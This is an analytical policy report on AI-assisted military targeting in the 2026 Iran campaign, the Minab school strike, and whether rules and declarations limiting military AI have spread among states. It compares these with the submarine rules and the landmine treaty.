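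### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

The clearest public figures on AI-assisted war come from the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The first day's total was more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says that was ten times what was possible before Maven, and experts cited by RTÉ put it at roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

The White House reported more than 13,000 targets for the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, which is a third of the first day's figure. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says they included over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Part of the opening pace must have come from target lists that planners had prepared before the war, so a force that bought only the software should not expect to match it.

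Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model, Claude, contributed. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps operators work with Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets. Both accounts could be true, because the Post was describing Maven and Claude together, and Maven could draw up target lists before it had a language model.

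Klare adds that after an attack the combined system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Reviewers then face new proposals while aircraft are still acting on the earlier ones.

Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, as Defense One notes. No official has said how long those people spent on each target in Iran, or how many civilian deaths they were prepared to accept. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, calls the time for review "exceedingly small" but gives no figure (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

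### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. AP (2026) reports that Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door, but Iran fenced it off between 2013 and 2016 and turned it into a school.

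American records still listed the building as a military site. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a program that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. The central database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

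The images that planners used were reportedly seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the fence was up and the analyst had seen what had changed, but the system for passing on that evidence failed.

So the false label did not come from AI, and Maven's role came later. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven recommended the site, among others, for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

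Officials had told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed "human error in wartime". This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because software can quickly pass a person's mistake on to the people who order strikes.

It is unclear whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. More time with the same record would not have helped, since earlier reviewers had that time and missed it, but comparing the record with newer information might have. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that intelligence officers are supposed to verify old target data against imagery from another agency. A further check, called target vetting, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone did it for Minab. If planners skipped these steps because Maven had filled the target list so fast,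 AI contributed to the deaths, but if they would have skipped them anyway, the same thing could have happened without AI.

Jack Shanahan, a former head of Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades, and recalled that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. That decline began before the software was introduced, but the software makes it easier to overlook because targets keep appearing.

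AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab, and concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building itself. The White House rejected the mission's report. The finding about the aim is consistent with the false-label account, in which the missile hit the target planners had chosen.

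### What the speed achieved

Steckler's August study for the Carnegie Endowment gives foreign general staffs reasons to doubt that they need to strike 1,000 targets a day, a conclusion they might draw from the Iran campaign. In his account, the American systems are mostly narrow tools that help people process data. They made air strikes faster and more numerous but changed neither the way the United States fights nor the result. He compares the strike totals to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which were a notoriously poor measure of success.

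Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory, and events since August have supported him. By late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. O'Connor reports that in July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Faster target nomination had helped to use up the list without ending the war.

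Steckler's conclusion has limits as a lesson for other states. Iran is a large country and the United States did not invade it, so air strikes alone may have been unable to win the war, however fast they were. A state that had to stop an armoured column in two days could benefit far more from the same software. Steckler expects that a total war against an equally strong opponent would remove most of the obstacles to military AI, partly by shortening reviews. States preparing for such a war may therefore dismiss the lesson about speed from Iran.

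### Who has copied what

Armed forces with similar problems often develop similar tools independently, so similarity alone does not show that one copied another. Evidence of copying can include an official who cites the foreign example, a purchase of the same product, or a change in plans soon after that example became known.

| State | What it did | Evidence that it followed another force |
|---|---|---|
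| Britain | Announced a "digital targeting web" in 2025 to link sensors and weapons by 2027, at a cost of over £1 billion | The government cited lessons from Ukraine |
| France | Built its own AI command system, Arcadia | A senior general called it a response to Maven |
| Poland | Signed a contract for Maven in 2026 | It chose the same product, though many motives could explain that |
| China | Sought AI tools to find targets and support commanders | Its officers study American and Ukrainian methods, but its plans are older than these wars |
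| India | Used AI tools to combine intelligence in its 2025 conflict with Pakistan | None in public |

Britain is the strongest case of a country copying what it observed in another country's war. Ministers argued that Ukraine had become much deadlier early in the war by shortening the time between seeing the enemy and striking, and Britain said it wanted to copy that speed. In September 2025 the government also announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI tools for planning and targeting that the company had already tested in Ukraine. Britain already had rules of its own in JSP 936, its directive on military AI, but none of the announcements described what Ukrainian reviewers do.

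Training can give the same partial picture. The Wall Street Journal reported that about ten Ukrainians using Delta played the enemy during a 2025 exercise in Estonia and, in half a day, mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 other strikes. The NATO soldiers they attacked had good reason to want such a system, but they could not learn from the number of destroyed vehicles how Delta's users decide whether a truck near a village belongs to a farmer.

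China has watched these wars closely. Reuters found nearly 100 articles on the war in Ukraine in Chinese defence journals by early 2023, many of them about Starlink satellites and American missiles. But Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, had already found in 2017 that China's early thinking on military AI drew on careful study of US programmes, and China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. Both predate the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The Chinese tenders for targeting tools may therefore owe something to American ideas and little to those wars.

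China has also drawn lessons about how to defeat such systems. Steckler cites reports that it trains soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", in which they corrupt the enemy's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms and strike its data centres. An army that practises these methods must expect to face them, which gives it a selfish reason to keep people who question what the software shows. Those people would be checking for decoys, though, rather than for civilian sites such as schools.

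India seems more likely to have developed its military AI in parallel than to have copied other countries. Its government set up a task force on military AI in 2018, and any army facing a neighbour across a long border, with more sensor feeds than it can follow, would want software to combine them. Without an Indian document that mentions a foreign model, similarity to foreign systems is weak evidence of copying.

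*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. They could share review procedures through it as easily as tactics, but the network's existence does not show which they share.

Drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, which could be mistaken for evidence that the cartels got the idea from that war. Kempkey and colleagues, who describe the case, add that only human skill had spread by then, not knowledge of AI.

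No government is known to have named Lavender as a model. But a state that had adopted a 20-second check after reading about Gaza would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence that nobody has copied the practice. The public record shows that several states have copied the aim of striking faster, but not whether any of them added or removed a review step because of what they saw.

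### When a failure leads to more checks

A force that sees another bomb a school may instead decide to check its own records before it needs them. The best-documented response to Minab comes from the force that carried out the strike. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which retells a Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians are using a building. Central Command also draws on more public information and has tightened its rules for refreshing old targets before a strike.

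These changes address the failure at Minab directly. A comparison with an ordinary online map might have flagged the school for a second look. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so the next user of that database may find the same false label. No one has published a test of how many mislabelled buildings the new functions catch.

The United States concluded that it should add checks to Maven and give it to more people, and has not become warier of the software itself. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

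Because some of the new checks are software, they could spread to other countries more easily than new habits. NATO and Poland have contracts for Maven, and an update could add the functions that flag doubtful buildings. NATO decides which updates to install, and neither customer has said whether it will get the new checks. France is building its own system, so it would have to learn of the changes and write its own version.

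There is little evidence that the Minab school strike has changed practice in another country. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer recognized in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. If the danger was already familiar, the strike confirmed a caution that Ukrainians had learned from their own war.

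One army's failure can change what others do. Britain, which had its own stock of M85 bomblets, agreed in 2008 to give them up after so many failed to explode in Lebanon in 2006. Outsiders could measure that failure by counting duds in the fields. In Minab they can count the dead, but they cannot see what was on the analyst's screen, who approved the target or which check nobody made. Another armed force would need those details to know what to fix.

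Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm who worked with the Saudi-led coalition, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He also said that military AI tools seldom include features for preventing civilian harm because armed forces seldom ask for them. Other buyers would learn what to ask for if a detailed account of Minab were made public.

The Pentagon has published such an account quickly before. In 2021 it took less than a month to accept responsibility for the Kabul strike that killed ten civilians and explain what had happened. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in June 2026 that the report on the Minab strike would come out "when the appropriate time is right". By 26 November, nearly nine months after that strike, the Pentagon had still not released it.

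## Restraints spread by declaration and treaty

Governments publish rules, so an armed force can learn of a rule without seeing anyone follow it. A rule spreads when states borrow wording from another state's policy, endorse a joint declaration, or join a treaty that makes the rule binding. The rule can spread without the technology, since a government can accept limits on AI targeting software before it owns any. A government can also own the software for years without accepting limits.

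It is an old question whether such rules change what forces do in war, and submarines and landmines suggest different answers.

### The submarine rules of 1930 and 1936

In 1930 the main naval powers agreed in London on how submarines could treat merchant ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if land or another ship was close enough, given the sea and weather conditions. A 1936 protocol repeated the rule without an expiry date, and nearly 50 states accepted it, including Germany.

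The rule was precise, but it was very hard for submarines to follow because they relied on staying hidden. To stop a freighter, a submarine had to surface, where one gun on the freighter's deck could sink it. The submarine had no room for 40 extra sailors, and the freighter's radio operator could call for help while the submarine waited.

The rule began to fail on the first day of Britain's war with Germany, and each side's steps away from it gave the other a reason to go further. On 3 September 1939 a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people, apparently because its captain mistook the liner for an armed ship. Germany had ordered its captains to follow the rule, but it loosened those orders over the next months. Britain meanwhile armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and try to ram them. In May 1940 Britain declared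 a zone off southern Scandinavia where it would attack ships on sight, and in August Germany announced that it would sink ships around Britain on sight.

The United States had entered the First World War largely because German submarines sank merchant ships without warning. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. American submarines went on to sink more than 1,000 Japanese merchant ships.

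Legro compared the submarine rules with the restraints on bombing cities and using gas, assessing how precise each one was, how long it had lasted and how widely states accepted it. On those measures the submarine rules should have held up well, but they soon collapsed, while armies in Europe hardly used gas in battle. He attributes the difference to what each service saw as its job. The German navy saw submarines as a weapon against trade. The British navy, built around battleships, had little interest in that kind of war and kept to the rules for months after Germany's breaches gave it an excuse to stop. Few army leaders on either side wanted to fight with gas.

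The American case fits his explanation less well. US submarine crews had trained mainly to attack warships, so their habits should have favoured restraint. But Japan was an island nation dependent on imported oil, and American naval leaders knew that sinking its freighters could cripple it. That military advantage outweighed both the rule and the crews' habits.

The rule survived as law. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken it. However, the tribunal cited British orders and American conduct in the Pacific, and did not base his sentence on those breaches.

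A rule requiring an analyst to study each AI-proposed target for half an hour would have the same weakness as the submarine rules. It would remove much of the speed the force bought the software for, and would mainly protect people on the other side. More precise wording would make a breach easier to recognise, but the submarine rules were also precise.

### The landmine ban

The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines did better for more than 25 years. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer mines that explode when a person steps on or comes near them. More than 160 states joined, and together they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join.

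Some states that stayed out of the treaty also changed their behavior. Open trade in these mines almost stopped, and the number of producing countries fell from about 50 to around a dozen. The United States hardly used such mines after the 1991 Gulf War, although it kept a stockpile and gave some to Ukraine in 2024. The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change what people expect even of states that refuse to join it.

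The treaty was only partly responsible, since the United States had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before governments signed it. Rich armies could also replace the mines with other weapons, including mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. Campaigners could monitor the ban because exploded mines leave wounded people and fragments that an expert can identify. They publish a yearly report that lists the governments still laying mines.

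In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, and all five had left by February 2026. Each borders Russia, which never joined the treaty and has mined large parts of Ukraine. They argued that keeping the ban would put them at a disadvantage if Russia attacked. Ukraine, also a member, declared that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for that. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so having a dangerous neighbour does not by itself explain why countries left.

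The mine ban held among states that did not expect to need mines, and it influenced even some that had never accepted it. Five governments left when they came to fear an invasion by a country that did not observe it. The treaty plainly forbade what they wanted to do, and they withdrew rather than cheat, so they had to give six months' notice and defend the decision in public. The rules on military AI are much looser, and a force could change its practice completely without withdrawing from any agreement.

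### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires developers to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials review many of these weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

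The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Some flexibility makes sense, since a ship's gun shooting down incoming missiles leaves less time for checks than a drone searching a town for launchers. But without any minimum, it is very hard to show that a force has fallen below the standard.

Other governments could adopt the American idea in their own words. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This is close to what Acharya calls localisation, and it kept the flexibility of the American policy. An officer could not tell from the British and American phrases alone which country expected more checking.

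The directive concerns weapons, so a program that proposes 1,000 targets a day for people to approve is largely outside it, even if those people have no time to examine the targets.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States promoted its approach abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it presented in The Hague in February 2023 and finalised that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration applies to military AI in general, and the State Department's explanation explicitly includes decision-support systems.

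Endorsing states promise, among other things, to:

- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences;
- train the people who use or approve AI systems to understand their limits and resist automation bias;
- test systems for clearly defined uses, throughout their service life;
- keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

An armed force that did all this with its targeting software would have most of the human-control practices and testing norms that matter here. But the declaration is not binding, and endorsing states do not have to report what they have done. Its targeting restraints come from existing law, so it adds no limit on how many civilian deaths a commander may accept.

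The text also became weaker as Washington looked for support. The February draft called for personnel to exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment". The November version still called for appropriate care, but it dropped the reference to human judgment and a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons.

The Netherlands began a parallel effort in the same week of February 2023 by hosting the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about 60 countries endorsed the summit's "Call to Action", and about as many endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" that followed in South Korea in 2024. China supported the first document but not the second. The Blueprint mentions combat decision-support systems as well as weapons.

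In February 2026, at the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 countries endorsed the "Pathways to Action". The United States and China did not endorse it, and they sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the fall mainly to politics among allies. A government unsure of its standing with Washington hesitates to sign a statement that Washington may oppose. If they are right, the missing signatures are weak evidence of how those countries' forces treat AI. The documents mostly contain common-sense commitments, such as obeying the law of war, so endorsing one never required much of a country. A country that signed in 2024 but not in 2026 may be using the same procedures.

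Horowitz has a stake in the subject, since he worked on the revised directive and the declaration as a Pentagon official. But support for discussing military AI, which is easier to get than agreement on limits, has been wider than the A Coruña figure suggests. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 159 to two for a resolution on military AI led by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution asked governments for their views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, which include decision support.

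### The United States changes its own rules

By the time of the A Coruña summit, the Pentagon was moving away from the caution in its declaration. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which introduced the "any lawful use" terms, set a target of fielding new AI models within 30 days of their public release. It declared that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully behave as intended. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

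That last step matters because many American constraints on military AI, including Directive 3000.09, are not statutes. There is no public evidence that the board has waived any part of the directive. But an ally that copied the American review system in 2023 copied one that American officials can now set aside more easily. The 30-day target also leaves little time for the testing the declaration calls for.

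In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put some of these rules into law. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would start to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and return to manual control. Systems would have to give operators adequate data for monitoring and record how targets were selected. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

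Investigators of an attack like the one in Minab could use the targeting records to check which data led to the choice of target. An ally that bought the same product might also get the recording function, because a supplier would probably not build a separate version without it.

The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Its draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to select nuclear targets. The draft would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

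The draft had some support from both parties. Democrats wrote most of the language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the main text. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the committee adopted a measure from Senator Mark Kelly that would write the 2023 policy into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told the journal that Congress was responding partly to concern among allies. If he is right, countries that follow American rules would be helping to preserve them, which is unusual.

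The bill then stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating it, ten votes short of the 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 to 206, MeriTalk reports. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, could still compare the House bill only with the committee's text. A week later the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

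On 12 November Democrats were pushing to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel from the defense bill, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). The committee's AI rules had not become law by then. Even if the final act includes them, negotiators may change the definitions that decide which software the rules cover.

Congress has already set one smaller requirement. In the defence act for 2026, it ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Allies could use the framework too if the Pentagon shares it.

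### Geneva, November 2026

The most direct attempt at a binding international rule took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026. Before the convention's November review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting these negotiations.

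Most governments favoured a treaty. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters. The group campaigns for such a treaty, but other accounts also describe a majority. If all 98 were members of the convention, they made up about three-quarters of its membership. But the convention decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision.

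Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last two days. The original plan was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, a proposal for a "framework protocol" puzzled many delegates. The proposal became one for a protocol, and then for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

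At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called for members to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The final decision, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", left the instrument's legal status open.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also says activists accused both countries, but advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for that week's obstruction. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could take a more pessimistic view.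 According to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, she urged governments to start work on a strong instrument the following Monday.

Consensus has the advantage that any agreement would need the acceptance of Russia and the United States, two of the leading developers of these weapons. But they can also use the rule to keep any agreement weak. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue one elsewhere.

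The landmine ban began this way. In 1996 members of the same convention agreed on mine rules that many governments thought too weak. That October Canada invited governments that wanted a full ban to negotiate one separately, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty 14 months later. A similar group could write a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States, and it might influence them as the mine ban influenced the United States. But the United States would probably be harder to influence this time, because it had other weapons to use in place of mines and it regards military AI as central to its future forces.

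Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might do little about decision-support systems, because a person approves their recommendations. Together the texts leave a gap there:

| Text | Covers targeting software whose output a person approves? | Who has to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Mostly not | The Pentagon, which can rewrite it |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Nobody; states endorse it voluntarily |
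| Summit documents | Yes | Nobody; states endorse them voluntarily |
| Senate committee's draft | Possibly, depending on the final definitions | The Pentagon, if the draft becomes law |
| Planned UN instrument | Not unless members widen its subject | Undecided |

None of the international texts that cover decision support is binding, and the one that might become binding covers a different subject. The House committee's proposal to extend the directive to target-development software would partly close this gap, but only for American forces.

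### Which endorsing states wrote rules of their own

A voluntary declaration can still work if governments turn it into orders that their own officers must follow. Britain, the clearest example, endorsed the declaration and the first two summit documents, and its 2024 directive on military AI, JSP 936, binds its defence ministry. But Britain had published its main principles in 2022, before the declaration existed, so it may have endorsed the declaration because it already agreed with it.

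Japan also endorsed the declaration, and in June 2025 its defence ministry issued guidelines for developing equipment that uses AI. Officials sort projects by risk, give the riskier ones closer legal and technical review, and do not allow the development of lethal weapons outside human control. The timing fits the idea that the declaration encouraged national rules. However, the guidelines cover research and development, so an imported targeting program might not get the same review.

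Australia endorsed the declaration, but its published targeting doctrine still does not specify whose standard a commander should apply when a partner's AI model recommends a strike. The allies that use NATO's Maven also have the alliance's own principles, which are as general as the declaration.

India did not endorse the declaration, but in October 2024 its armed forces introduced a framework for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy, with reliability and safety among its principles. India had its own reasons to want this, since its troops would suffer if the tools failed. The list of endorsements is therefore a poor guide to national practice, since it omits India, which has testing rules, and includes a country that has left an important question unanswered.

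Written rules are also easier to compare than actual practice. None of these governments is known to have published how long its reviewers spend on AI-proposed targets or how many they reject. Campaigners against landmines could check a government's promise by looking for new mines and new victims, but outsiders do not yet have a similar way to check a promise to train operators against automation bias.

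### Can middle powers keep the rules alive?

Horowitz and Kahn think middle powers should continue the summits whether or not the United States and China take part. The Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain have organised them, so the process never depended on American leadership. The summits could also provide the practical help that the United States used to give through the Political Declaration, such as advice to smaller armed forces on using AI safely. Horowitz and Kahn admit that going ahead alone may make a broad consensus less likely, but they consider waiting for Washington a mistake because forces are already adopting these tools, with haphazard policies or none, and have little chance to learn from one another.

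This is more convincing for testing and training than for limits on civilian harm. Most forces want software that works, and a small force may not know how to test it. South Korea could teach a partner to plant false targets in an exercise without help from Washington. A rule that slows attacks to protect civilians is harder to sustain. Governments may abandon it when they feel threatened, as the five European states abandoned the mine ban, and middle powers often feel threatened.

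Middle powers also buy or borrow much of their military AI. A middle power may write a careful rule that its officers can't follow because the software doesn't show how old the data are or why it chose a target.

But buyers can also put pressure on suppliers. The 35 governments that endorsed the 2026 document could agree to buy targeting software only if it logs every review, shows the age of its data and comes with error rates for different terrain and weather. A supplier would have to do this work only once to sell to all 35, and its other customers might benefit too. The three requirements would also be easier to check than a promise of appropriate care, and a government could refuse delivery if one wasn't met.

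There is no sign that the 35 have discussed this. Many of them would compete for the same scarce systems, and a government that expects an attack may accept whichever system it can get soonest. Middle powers can probably maintain the norm among themselves and build some of it into the tools they buy, but they could not make the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army, which have the most advanced targeting software, review targets more carefully.
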